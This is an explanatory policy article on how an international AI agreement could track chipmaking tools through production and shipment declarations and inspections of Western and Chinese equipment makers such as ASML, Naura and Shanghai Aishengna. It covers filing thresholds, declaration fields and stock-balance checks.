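# Reciprocal declarations and inspections of Western and Chinese chipmaking equipment makers

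## Why an AI agreement would track chipmaking tools

Chipmaking tools are the machines that turn blank discs of silicon into computer chips. A few companies build the most advanced ones: ASML in the Netherlands, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. China's toolmakers include SMEE, Naura, AMEC and SiCarrier. If governments agreed to limit artificial intelligence (AI), they might ask all these companies to report the machines they build and ship, and to let foreign inspectors check the reports. No such arrangement exists, but researchers have sketched parts of one, mostly by borrowing from nuclear arms control.

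Training a leading AI model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised processors, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, and processors in those numbers are far easier to find than software. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes a regime in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips go only to those centres.

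Chips already sold are harder to track than new ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to trace the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million to a particular company and attributed 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown holders. New chips all come from a few factories, which depend on machines from even fewer suppliers.

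### How tools limit the supply of chips

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer (a thin polished disc of silicon) and builds circuits on it layer by layer. A deposition tool lays down a film of material. The fab coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography tool prints a circuit pattern on that coating with light. An etching tool then removes the film wherever the coating leaves it bare. Cleaning tools wash off the residue, and measurement tools check that the pattern has the right dimensions and lines up with the layer below. The fab then repeats the cycle for the next layer. The process can take more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, use 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

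Advanced AI chips need particular tools because their features are so small. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. Immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography (immersion DUV) uses light of 193 nanometres and puts water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. It is the most advanced lithography that Chinese fabs use in production. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses light of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML sells the machines. A fab without EUV can still make quite fine features by splitting one layer's pattern across several exposures, with extra deposition and etching in between. This takes longer and spoils more wafers. It also makes the fab more dependent on its etching and deposition tools, so a count of lithography machines alone would not fully measure what it can produce.

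A verifier who knows how many chipmaking tools a country has can calculate the most wafers it could produce. If the country has *N* machines of one type, each handling *r* wafers an hour for *h* hours a year, and every wafer must pass through that type of machine *p* times, it can finish at most *N × r × h ÷ p* wafers a year. With invented numbers, ten lithography machines that each handle 200 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year give 14 million passes, which is enough for 350,000 finished wafers at 40 passes per wafer. The same calculation works for etchers, deposition tools and other equipment. The lowest result is the country's limit, so extra etchers don't raise output if there are too few lithography machines.

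A tool count gives only an upper limit on a fab's AI chip output. The same machines make phone processors and AI chips, and the count does not show how the fab divides its wafers between them. The limit also rises if the fab learns to spoil fewer wafers. Still, a fab's need for a complete set of tools helps the verifier. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* points out that the leading suppliers' products are complementary. A fab also needs service engineers, spare parts and constant adjustment, so anyone hiding a fab has to hide all of these along with the tools.

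### Declarations and inspections

A declaration is a formal report, made under an agreement, of tools that a company or state has built, held, shipped, moved or scrapped. The company or state that must file it is the declarant. In an inspection, officials visit a site and compare what they find with the declaration. The inspectorate is the body that receives declarations and sends inspectors.

Under nuclear non-proliferation treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to measure it. This has worked well at declared sites but less well elsewhere. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found that the older IAEA system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. It also found that each of the weapons programmes involved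 was exposed by other means or abandoned before it produced a bomb.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division for computing, between confirming that owners use AI chips as they declare and confirming that nobody is using chips in secret. By analogy, an inspectorate for chipmaking tools would have to check the declared machines and also look for undeclared ones.

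### What the published proposals ask of toolmakers

Of the proposals, Baker's brings inspection closest to the toolmaker's own premises. In an appendix, Baker imagines an agreement under which states notify an international organisation of all their cutting-edge AI chips "and of the machines that make them", with locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers. A state could cheat by under-reporting the output of declared machines, slipping undeclared machines into a declared fab, or building a secret fab. The last two methods require machines that somebody supplied without reporting them, so Baker extends verification to the machines' supply chain. Certain production sites in that chain would file inventories of chipmaking machines, and inspectors would monitor procurement. "Highly centralized suppliers" would "perhaps" also have video cameras and portal monitoring, meaning continuous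 checks on what leaves through the factory gates.

Baker calls this "not a policy suggestion". The appendix is meant to show that verifiers could assemble a reliable system mostly from methods with a nuclear precedent. Baker is also wary of going beyond counting. Examining the machines to confirm that they build the required features into chips might disrupt production and expose more secrets. Monitoring toolmakers also has a rough nuclear counterpart. Baker recounts that under the 2015 deal with Iran, the IAEA was to monitor the areas where Iran produced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Only Iran accepted those terms, so the deal is a precedent for the method but not for reciprocity.

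*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that controls transfers of chipmaking equipment more strictly than transfers of chips. Under Article VI, a technical body tracks every transfer of AI chips and of the equipment that makes them. Chip transfers within or between member states have a presumption of approval, but each equipment transfer needs consensus in an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The council is to weigh the risk that the receiving state will divert the machine or quit the treaty. Transfers to buyers outside the treaty face a presumption of denial.

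The difference exists because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a fab can produce them for many. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave.

Scher and colleagues' notes on the article do not discuss one consequence of the words "within or between." Read literally, those words would bar Naura from selling an etching tool for AI chips to a fab in Shanghai without Washington's consent, and Applied Materials from selling one to a fab in Arizona without Beijing's. The rule does not cover equipment for other advanced chips when it stays among members. But they acknowledge that some of the same processes produce both kinds of chip, and they leave the detailed definitions of AI chips and relevant hardware to an annex that nobody has written. Those definitions will determine how much of the toolmakers' ordinary business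 requires a foreign government's consent.

The draft has less detail on factory monitoring. Article VI covers "key inputs to chip production", and the notes give EUV machines as an example, so the article would seem to apply to ASML. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. Under that treaty, inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles leaving a plant that were large enough to carry a missile.

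Other measures could track a tool after it leaves its maker. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that important firms in the supply chain register their production sites and document each transfer and storage of components, a practice known as chain of custody. They also list tracking by intelligence agencies and an international body, covering everything from raw materials to EUV machines. They rate this as medium in feasibility and one to three years away, and leave the details to future work. Baker adds cameras and location devices for machines in transit, and supervised destruction at the end of their lives.

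Most proposals would place inspections at the fab. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits there, and they note that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise pairs fab inspections with limits on access to EUV machines and silicon wafers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are the most explicit about tools. Their main subject is a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside an AI chip and attest to how its owner uses it, and they want a registry to stop anyone making AI chips without this processor. The registry would also cover some chipmaking equipment. Inspectors would check at random that each machine was at its registered facility and working on its registered production line,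 but they would not visit the company that built it.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes enlisting the firms that sell chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, to help keep their products from being used for prohibited work. Toolmakers could plausibly do something similar, since they know where they installed their machines and often service them for years.

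Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and sorted their measures into categories. They found tracking of chip production in six proposals, fab inspections in three and export controls on fab equipment in two. None of their categories covers declarations by toolmakers or inspections of toolmakers' plants. The comparison is coarse (it omits the equipment controls that Scher and Thiergart recommend), so the missing category is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the individual texts.

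There is a reasonable case for leaving toolmakers until later. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. If dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, smaller hidden fabs become possible, and tracking chipmaking tools would help. But they expect hidden data centres to defeat inspectors sooner, so effort should go there first.

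### The missing Chinese toolmakers

That case depends on the supply chain staying concentrated. Scher and colleagues base their confidence on the fact that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips and that only ASML makes EUV machines. They address China in a single clause, which notes its "emerging domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips". Barnett warns that a more diffuse supply chain would make new chip production substantially harder to track. Chinese toolmakers are an obvious way this could happen, since a Chinese fab that can buy its equipment domestically no longer needs the closely watched foreign suppliers.

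Article VI and its notes do not name SMEE, Naura, AMEC or SiCarrier, and neither do Baker's appendix, Aarne and Petrie's registry or the supply-chain entries in Scher and Thiergart. Article VI's general wording would still apply to them, because it is meant to ensure that "unmonitored supply chains are not established", a purpose that plainly covers a Chinese toolmaker selling to a Chinese fab. But these proposals do not explain how such a company would file a declaration, who would vouch for it, or what inspectors could see. Koopmanschap and Barten expressly set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which may be most of the problem for toolmakers on either side. An agreement that counted ASML's machines but missed those built in Shanghai would estimate Taiwan's maximum chip output fairly well, but not China's.

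Governments already monitor some of this trade through export controls, which require sellers to obtain a licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The United States controls sales to China of both advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It also maintains the Entity List of organisations that nobody may export controlled goods to without a licence. An inspectorate might use the shipping records these controls generate, but the controls exist to deny goods to a rival, which has no say in them and gains no information from them. Buyers also evade them. Aarne and Petrie write that after the United States tightened its definition of controlled AI chips in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds. A treaty would have to operate alongside these controls or replace some of them, and either way it would require cooperation from companies that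 the controls are meant to hold back.

Whether Chinese and Western toolmakers could take part on the same terms depends on whether that means equal rules, equal burden or equal assurance. Equal rules would mean that the same text applied to every toolmaker. Equal burden would mean that compliance was equally demanding for both sides. Equal assurance would mean that both sides were equally confident in each other's compliance.

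## The companies that would have to file

Negotiators would need to know which companies owe declarations, and in China that list changes quickly. In 2022 they would have put SMEE at the top for lithography. By July 2026 the reported builder of China's most advanced lithography machines was Shanghai Aishengna, which did not exist in 2022.

The table lists the main companies on both sides. The information on Chinese firms comes mostly from Tom's Hardware's mid-2026 survey *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, research by the sanctions-risk analysis company Kharon, and the Reuters report that identified Aishengna (Potkin, 2026).

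| Company | What it builds | Owners | Scale | Government with authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Lithography, including all commercial EUV machines | Public shareholders | About 130 immersion DUV machines a year | Netherlands |
| Applied Materials | Deposition, etching and other tools | Public shareholders | Among the four largest by 2025 sales | United States |
| Lam Research | Etching, deposition and cleaning | Public shareholders | Among the four largest by 2025 sales | United States |
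| Tokyo Electron | Wafer coating, etching, deposition and cleaning | Public shareholders | Among the four largest by 2025 sales | Japan |
| Naura | Etching, deposition and cleaning | Public and state shareholders | Fifth by 2025 sales | China |
| AMEC | Etching and deposition | Public and state shareholders | Revenue up more than 30 percent in 2025 | China |
| SiCarrier | Etching, deposition, measurement and testing | Huawei-backed | Reported orders above 10 billion yuan | China |
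| SMEE | Older types of lithography | State-linked shareholders | Most advanced product in the 90-nanometre class | China |
| AMIES | Lithography for chip packaging | Some of the same owners as SMEE | 500th machine in August 2025 | China |
| Yuliangsheng | Immersion DUV development | SiCarrier affiliate | Three test machines by late 2025, unconfirmed | China |
| Aishengna | Immersion DUV production | Two state-owned companies | Plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 | China |

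### Three governments on one side

ASML is subject to Dutch law, Tokyo Electron to Japanese law, and Applied Materials and Lam Research to American law. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts with an Executive Council of the United States and China. Agreeing on a declaration form would not give those two countries any power to make ASML fill it in.

American pressure can stop foreign companies from selling chipmaking machines to China, partly because the machines contain American parts. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026 and now before Congress, would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to five named Chinese companies and the servicing of machines they already own. According to Tom's Hardware, it would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align with it. But only the Dutch state can oblige a factory in the Netherlands to admit a foreign inspector, so the Netherlands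 and Japan would have to join the agreement themselves, and they would presumably want something in return.

The Dutch declarations might also reveal the most about China. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs make all of the country's advanced chips on ASML machines they have already installed. They are still buying, and China accounted for roughly 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. A verifier estimating the most wafers China could produce would therefore start with ASML's delivery records. ASML already publicises some of its counts. At a forum in Taiwan in September 2026, it said that four customers were running ten of its newest EUV machines and that three more were being shipped or installed, according to 东方财富网's *阿斯麦：High NA EUV迈向量产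 累计10台投入运作* (2026).

At least three governments would be involved, since Lam Research also builds tools in Malaysia and Applied Materials in Singapore. Other companies to consider are KLA, an American firm that is a leading maker of measurement tools, and Canon and Nikon in Japan. Canon and Nikon are the only lithography makers besides ASML to have survived from a field of more than a dozen, according to Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc*, a Vietnamese article on the industry.

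### China's established toolmakers

Chinese fabs bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. These figures come from China's semiconductor industry association, as reported by Tom's Hardware. The domestic share was above 40 percent for etching and thin-film deposition, 25 percent for measurement and 18 percent for lithography, where most of the domestic tools went to older production lines or to packaging. Declarations from foreign toolmakers alone would have missed about a third of China's purchases that year. They would probably miss more in future, because since the end of 2025 China has required fabs that add capacity to buy at least half of the equipment for it from domestic suppliers.

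Naura's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was 27.1 billion yuan (about $4 billion), more than four times what it was in all of 2020. It has orders extending into 2027. Naura and AMEC would be the easiest Chinese companies to fit into a system of declarations, since they sell established products to many customers and, as listed companies, already publish accounts.

SiCarrier is newer and less open. It brought around 30 tools to a trade fair in March 2025, three months after the United States put it on the Entity List. Its product range overlaps with those of Naura, AMEC and the big American firms.

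These companies' product lines will change. Naura has started to develop lithography tools. In March 2026 its head joined other Chinese chip executives in calling the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asking for national consolidation. If Beijing agrees, more of the companies in the table will merge or disappear.

SMEE was founded in 2002 and sells dry lithography machines, which have no water under the lens and print coarser patterns than immersion machines. In 2023 it announced an immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips. Tom's Hardware reports that no fab has deployed it, and a published claim of its success soon disappeared from the web. In November 2026 SMEE exhibited a model of a new dry machine and said that its machines had helped customers produce more than ten million wafers. *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, in the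 state newspaper Global Times, reported these claims and gave no performance figures except SMEE's own.

In February 2025 SMEE spun off AMIES, which focuses on packaging, the stage at which a factory encloses finished chips and connects them to each other. Kharon found in patent and corporate records that SMEE had since transferred several thousand patents to AMIES, in whole or in part, and sold it two wholly owned subsidiaries. The two companies share board members, two direct minority owners, and state-owned parents further up the ownership chain. Only SMEE is on the Entity List. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Kharon that the spin-off could have had legitimate business motives, but that it had created a company that could buy American goods more easily.

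### Shanghai Aishengna

The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported, on 27 July 2026, that a state-backed company in Shanghai was building immersion DUV machines, but it did not name the company. The next day an unnamed source told Potkin that the company was Aishengna, which had taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng.

The production claims come from unnamed people, but corporate records give firmer evidence about the company. Aishengna dates from August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan, or about $1 billion. Its two shareholders are Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust, both state-owned. It has no website, has published nothing about its operations and did not respond to Reuters. It shares an address with Yuliangsheng. All About Industries, a trade publication, infers that Yuliangsheng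 handles development and Aishengna handles manufacturing.

Reports conflict on whether Aishengna has delivered any machines. Potkin wrote that chipmakers expected them during 2026. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said Aishengna had already delivered its first five. Li (2026) was more cautious in *China's DUV shock*, which DIGITIMES published the same day, and described the company as "coordinating limited production". All About Industries gives the 2026 total as five in one place and six in another.

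Some of the confusion may be over what counts as a delivery. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been testing a Yuliangsheng machine since September 2025, and Yuliangsheng had reportedly placed three machines in fabs for testing by the end of that year. One reporter could count such a machine as delivered, while another might wait until the customer accepted it. After the July reports, Soha noted that no chipmaker had confirmed using Aishengna's machines in production.

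The machine reportedly prints 28-nanometre features in a single exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with several. It is most comparable to an ASML model from 2008. Nobody has published its speed or its overlay, which is how accurately it aligns one layer with the next. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical parts still come from Japan and that supplier delays have limited production in 2026 to about five machines.

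ASML plans to have capacity for about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and 30 percent more in 2027, according to 段's *中國國產DUV正式量產！艾司摩爾霸主地位不保？*. UBS analysts think China will need another two to five years to mass-produce immersion machines. Even after a fab receives a new kind of lithography machine, Soha estimates that it needs two years or more to evaluate the machine and approve it for production.

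Still, a verifier could not ignore five machines. ASML's best immersion machine handles 330 wafers an hour. If Aishengna's were as fast, five of them would add about 290,000 finished wafers a year to China's maximum possible output, using the invented figures from earlier (7,000 hours a year and 40 passes per wafer). Twenty-five would add about 1.4 million. The real machines are almost certainly slower, but a cautious inspectorate would have no firm basis for a lower estimate while their speed is secret.

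### The EUV prototype

China's EUV programme is further from a product, and it is hard to say which company owns it. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, the machine generates EUV light but has not yet exposed a wafer. More than 3,000 researchers work on the programme. Huawei coordinates it, and SMEE integrates the system.

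Estimates of when China's EUV machine will be ready vary widely. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. UBS is much more sceptical. Its analyst puts China where ASML was in 2004, about 15 years before ASML's EUV machines reached volume production, and Soha reports that the bank considers EUV out of reach for the next decade. These dates partly refer to different milestones, because a machine can produce EUV light and still be years away from printing chips that customers would buy.

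The published figures for light sources support the sceptics, at least on commercial production. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, while the sources in ASML's production machines deliver roughly 600. A team led by a former ASML employee has achieved a conversion efficiency of 3.42 percent with a different design, but a commercial source would need about 5.5 percent.

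### Naming companies or naming activities

An agreement that lists the companies that must file could miss companies founded later. Suppose that in early 2023 negotiators had signed one requiring SMEE, Naura, AMEC and SiCarrier to declare their tools. In August of that year Shanghai's state companies set up Aishengna, which does not have to declare anything because it is not on the list. Engineers move there from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. SMEE keeps declaring its dry machines accurately, and inspectors who visit find only those. Aishengna builds five immersion machines and declares none of them, which the agreement allows.

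Extending the duty to subsidiaries and affiliates would help only a little. It might cover Yuliangsheng through SiCarrier, but Aishengna's two recorded shareholders are not on the list either. The United States adopted a similar ownership test for the Entity List, called the Affiliates Rule, then suspended it in November 2025. The rule would have covered SMEE's majority-owned subsidiaries, including the two it later sold to AMIES. AMIES is more like a sister company of SMEE than a subsidiary, so a majority-ownership test could easily fail to cover it.

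The parties could add Aishengna to the list once they knew about it. But almost three years passed between its founding and the Reuters report, and China would probably have to consent to each addition.

The agreement should therefore require a declaration from anyone who builds a chipmaking tool above a stated capability in a member state's territory, and hold the state responsible for any missing declarations. Under this rule, Aishengna would have had to file as soon as it built a covered machine. China could still hide the company, but doing so would violate the agreement. The rule would also cover Canon, Nikon and KLA if their tools met the threshold, and Lam Research's factory in Malaysia if Malaysia joined.

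A threshold based on the type of light would be simple to check, but it would miss machines that don't use light to form the pattern. Prinano, a company in Hangzhou, sells a tool that presses the pattern into a soft coating with a mould. HK01's *繞開荷蘭巨頭ASML 中國首台納米壓印光刻機交付 製造成本降9成* reports a claimed resolution finer than 10 nanometres. An agreement meant to last should cover this method, even though Prinano's customer makes optical chips for laser sensors and the research firm SemiAnalysis doubts that the method will soon displace DUV or EUV in advanced processors.

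A threshold based on the pattern itself, covering any tool that can print features of, say, 45 nanometres or finer in one step, would include Aishengna's and Prinano's machines and exclude SMEE's current products. It would also exclude makers of much simpler equipment, such as Jiangsu Haisi Semiconductor. *Китай обойдётся и без ASML. Начались отгрузки автоматических литографов для 200-мм пластин* (2026) describes a machine from the company that makes tiny display lights and aligns patterns to within 500 nanometres. ASML's flagship immersion machine aligns them to within 2.5 nanometres.

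Toolmakers would have a reason to understate what their machines can do, and Aishengna has published no figures to check its declarations against. It would therefore be sensible for the filing rule to name some features that inspectors can see, such as water under the lens, and keep the pattern-size threshold as a catch-all for new designs. Etching and deposition tools would need separate thresholds.

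### Three difficult cases

AMIES is a good test of how the rule handles a spin-off. If SMEE moved an immersion project to AMIES, AMIES would owe declarations from its first covered machine, regardless of who owned the company. The machines already sold are a bigger problem. AMIES celebrated its 500th machine in August 2025, six months after its founding, so the count almost certainly includes machines SMEE built. Without a rule on succession, each company could leave it to the other to declare those machines. The agreement should make whoever acquires a product line responsible for its past sales records too.

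AMIES's packaging machines would probably fall below a threshold based on how fine a pattern a machine can print. Excluding them may be a mistake, since, as Kharon points out, advanced packaging can increase computing power without the best lithography. Negotiators would have to decide whether the agreement should cover packaging tools.

A duty to declare production or shipments would not cover the Shenzhen prototype, because it is not for sale. Beijing could argue that there is no capability to declare, because the machine has not exposed a wafer. The disagreement over its readiness would then become a legal dispute about whether anyone had to file. Huawei and SMEE could also each say the other was responsible.

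A workable version of the rule would require a site's operator to file a short notice when a laboratory there starts to assemble a machine designed to exceed the threshold, and a full declaration once the machine prints its first wafer. This would add paperwork for university laboratories in every member state, though few build whole lithography machines. The rule would also have to cover rebuilt machines. Reuters' sources said that the prototype's makers used parts from older ASML machines, and Chinese fabs have kept ageing ASML equipment running with parts from unofficial dealers.

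Component suppliers are the hardest case. Langdao Silex, a start-up founded by alumni of a Tsinghua University laboratory, showed a prototype EUV light source at a Shanghai industry fair in 2026. The company claims the source produces more than 15 watts but did not switch it on, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) reports that the investors include SMIC Capital and that volume production is three to five years away, but it calls the company Landau Flint. This discrepancy is another reason to distrust lists of names.

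Langdao does not build a complete lithography machine, so a rule for finished tools would not apply to it, which seems reasonable for a 15-watt prototype. But declarations of parts could help expose a hidden toolmaker. If Japan required its companies to declare exports of key lithography parts, inspectors could use the totals to help estimate how many machines Aishengna could have built, without relying on records that Beijing controls. A short list, perhaps only light sources and projection lenses, would be enough to start. Equal rules would also require declarations from ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, which makes ASML's lenses in Germany, so Germany would have to join as well.

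This check would weaken as Chinese suppliers replaced Japanese ones. Langdao says 90 percent of the components in its light source are already Chinese, but it has not said whether that is by number or by value.

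## What a production and shipment declaration would contain

A useful declaration would cover each machine from final assembly to scrapping. The toolmaker would give its government the details up to installation, and the government would send them to the inspectorate and be responsible for their accuracy. The machine's owner would report what happened to it after installation. The table shows a filing for a hypothetical immersion DUV machine.

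| Field | Invented entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tool type | Immersion DUV lithography | Settles which reporting rules apply |
| Capability | 193-nanometre light, 38-nanometre lines in one exposure, overlay of 2.5 nanometres, 300 wafers an hour | Feeds the estimate of a fab's maximum output |
| Serial numbers | Machine A-147, projection lens L-163 | Ties the form to a physical object |
| Assembly | Plant 2, 14 March 2028 | Adds the machine to the maker's stock |
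| Customer and site | Fab company B, Building 4, with street address | Shows where to look for it |
| Shipment | 2 April 2028 | Removes it from the maker's stock |
| Installation | 20 June 2028 | Confirms that it arrived |
| Upgrade | Faster wafer stage, 330 wafers an hour, February 2030 | Corrects the output estimate |
| Relocation | Building 7, May 2031 | Updates the address |
| Resale | Company C, September 2034 | Transfers the duty to report |
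| Scrapping | Frame melted down and lens destroyed, January 2041 | Closes the entry |

### Fields that need careful definitions

A machine's capability should mean what it can physically do, whatever chips the buyer intends to make. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) lists four properties of a lithography machine that regulators can measure: lens aperture (a wider one prints finer lines), overlay accuracy, wavelength, and whether the machine uses immersion. It cites SMIC's trials of a machine that was designed for 28-nanometre chips but that the company is now using for 7-nanometre ones.

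A declaration would also need to give each machine's exact model. In 2025 the US House Select Committee on the CCP reported on sales data it had obtained from ASML, Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Between 2023 and 2024, Chinese orders for an older ASML immersion model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled, while orders for two more advanced models fell to zero because of export restrictions. A declaration giving only the number of immersion machines would not have shown this change.

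A lithography machine takes months to assemble and test, so it is hard to say when one has been "built." The declaration could count a machine as built on the day the maker installs its projection lens. This would make it easy to compare the number of machines with the number of lenses, and it would stop a company from leaving nearly finished machines out of its declaration.

The form should record the place of assembly because toolmakers build in several countries. Payne and Sivakumar write in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that American regulators increasingly look at foreign assembly, servicing and software support as well as exports of complete tools. The American Enterprise Institute also considers whether Chinese firms could buy restricted parts through other countries and assemble a machine in China, though it thinks this would be much harder than buying a complete one. If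 this happened, the company that assembled the machine would have to file the declaration.

A declaration should give separate dates for shipment and installation, because a machine can spend months in transit, in a warehouse or in pieces on a fab floor. It should also give shipment dates for machines on loan. Each of Yuliangsheng's test machines, for instance, would have needed an entry when it left the factory, whether or not the fab had agreed to buy it.

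Upgrades are easy to overlook because some consist only of software. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened US rules on chipmaking equipment. According to the American Enterprise Institute, those rules restricted software that would adapt older DUV machines to multiple exposures, but Chinese engineers have reportedly developed their own ways to make 7-nanometre chips on the machines. ASML might never learn of such a change, so the fab would have to report it.

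The fab would also have to report relocation and resale, and the maker could often check these reports. DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and an American Enterprise Institute article notes that ASML often does this on site in China. A service engineer could confirm the machine's serial number and address at each visit. But the article recommends ending this servicing, and the MATCH Act would ban it at five Chinese companies. A ban might eventually make some machines unusable, but it would end the best routine source of information about where they are.

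Location devices are a possible substitute. The House committee recommends them for suitable chipmaking tools. The toolmaker would check each tool's location and tell the US government if it suspected a violation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) covers similar checks for chips and proposes that a government agency, the exporter or an accredited independent auditor could carry them out. Under an international agreement, the independent auditor or the inspectorate would probably need to do the checks, because Chinese fabs would have little reason to trust a device that reported to ASML or the US government.

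A scrapping entry has to account for the machine's valuable parts. If a dealer gets the lens, it could end up in another machine, as parts from older ASML machines reportedly have in the Shenzhen prototype.

### Which tools to cover

The declaration would cover lithography machines first, but it would also need to cover etching and deposition equipment. ASML told the House committee that its immersion machines could reach the 3-to-5-nanometre range only in combination with advanced etching and deposition equipment, and that the share of usable chips would probably be too low to make economic sense. A declaration limited to lithography would not show whether a fab was trying to make chips this way.

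The declaration could use either of two existing lists from American export controls. The shorter one covers more than three dozen types of tool that only advanced chip production needs. The broader one includes etching, deposition, cleaning and measurement tools, machines that heat wafers or implant charged atoms in them, and older lithography models. Fabs use these tools for ordinary chips as well as advanced ones. The shorter list would mean less paperwork, but it leaves out much of the equipment that a fab without EUV depends on.

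The House committee also proposes the much simpler test of whether a tool can process 300-millimetre wafers, the only size that advanced fabs use. The committee argues that a company can design a tool to fall just below a technical limit, but that a limit based on wafer size would be "virtually impossible to design around". Using this test to restrict sales to China, as the committee wants, would affect a great deal of ordinary chip production. It would do less economic harm in a declaration system, because reporting a sale does not prevent it.

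It would still produce a lot of forms. The committee estimates that making a single chip takes more than a hundred pieces of equipment, and a large fab has many copies of some of them. A sensible compromise would be to require:

- an entry for every EUV and immersion machine, and for any other tool that prints features below the agreed size
- an entry for every etching or deposition chamber that handles 300-millimetre wafers
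- yearly totals for each site for cleaning, measurement and other supporting tools.

The number of lithography entries would be manageable. ASML sold 418 lithography machines in 2024, according to the House committee. The American Enterprise Institute counts 374 DUV machines among ASML's shipments that year, including 129 immersion machines. The remaining 44 would be EUV machines, so ASML would have filed about 173 individual entries for its immersion and EUV machines.

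### Why etching tools are harder to count

Lithography machines are convenient to count. Each has one projection lens and costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and a fab cannot easily split one into two working machines.

Etching and deposition tools often come as modular systems. A central platform contains a robot that moves wafers through a vacuum, and several process chambers attached to the platform's sides do the etching or deposition. A customer can buy a platform with a few chambers and add others later, or replace a deposition chamber with an etching one.

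Suppose a toolmaker sells a customer 20 platforms with four chambers each, or 80 chambers in total. A year later the customer adds two chambers to every platform. The customer now has 120 chambers and up to 50 percent more capacity, but still only 20 platforms. If the toolmaker declares only platforms, its declarations won't show the increase. The toolmaker might also have recorded the added chambers as spare parts.

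The declaration should list each chamber's serial number, the platform it is attached to and the process it runs. For each new chamber it ships, a toolmaker should either identify the chamber being replaced or report the new one as an addition. Inspectors could then use the number of chambers to calculate a fab's maximum etching capacity. They would still need a separate speed for each process, because a deep etch occupies a chamber for much longer than a shallow one.

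These rules would cover Naura and AMEC, which a lithography-only agreement would largely miss. Both companies and their American and Japanese competitors would have to agree on what counts as a chamber.

### Making the numbers add up

At the end of the year, each toolmaker's figures should satisfy a simple equation:

**opening stock + built − shipped − scrapped = closing stock**

If a company starts the year with four finished lithography machines, builds 20, ships 18 and scraps one that failed its tests, it should have five left. If inspectors find four or six in the warehouse, the company has made a mistake or concealed something.

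But a company can falsify its declaration and still make the equation balance. Suppose it actually built 23 machines and secretly sent three to an undeclared fab.

| | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 4 | 4 |
| Built | 20 | 23 |
| Shipped | 18 | 21 |
| Scrapped | 1 | 1 |
| Closing stock | 5 | 5 |

Both columns balance, and inspectors who count the machines in the warehouse find the five they expect. The equation reveals careless errors and stolen machines, but not machines that a company leaves out of both production and shipments, so the inspectorate needs figures from someone other than the company.

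One source for checking the declared number of machines is the company that makes the projection lenses, since each machine uses one. Suppose the toolmaker began the year with six unused lenses, received 24 and finished with five. It also broke one and sent another to a customer as a replacement. Then 6 + 24 − 5 − 1 − 1, or 23, lenses went into new machines. If the toolmaker declared only 20 new machines, it has to explain the other three lenses.

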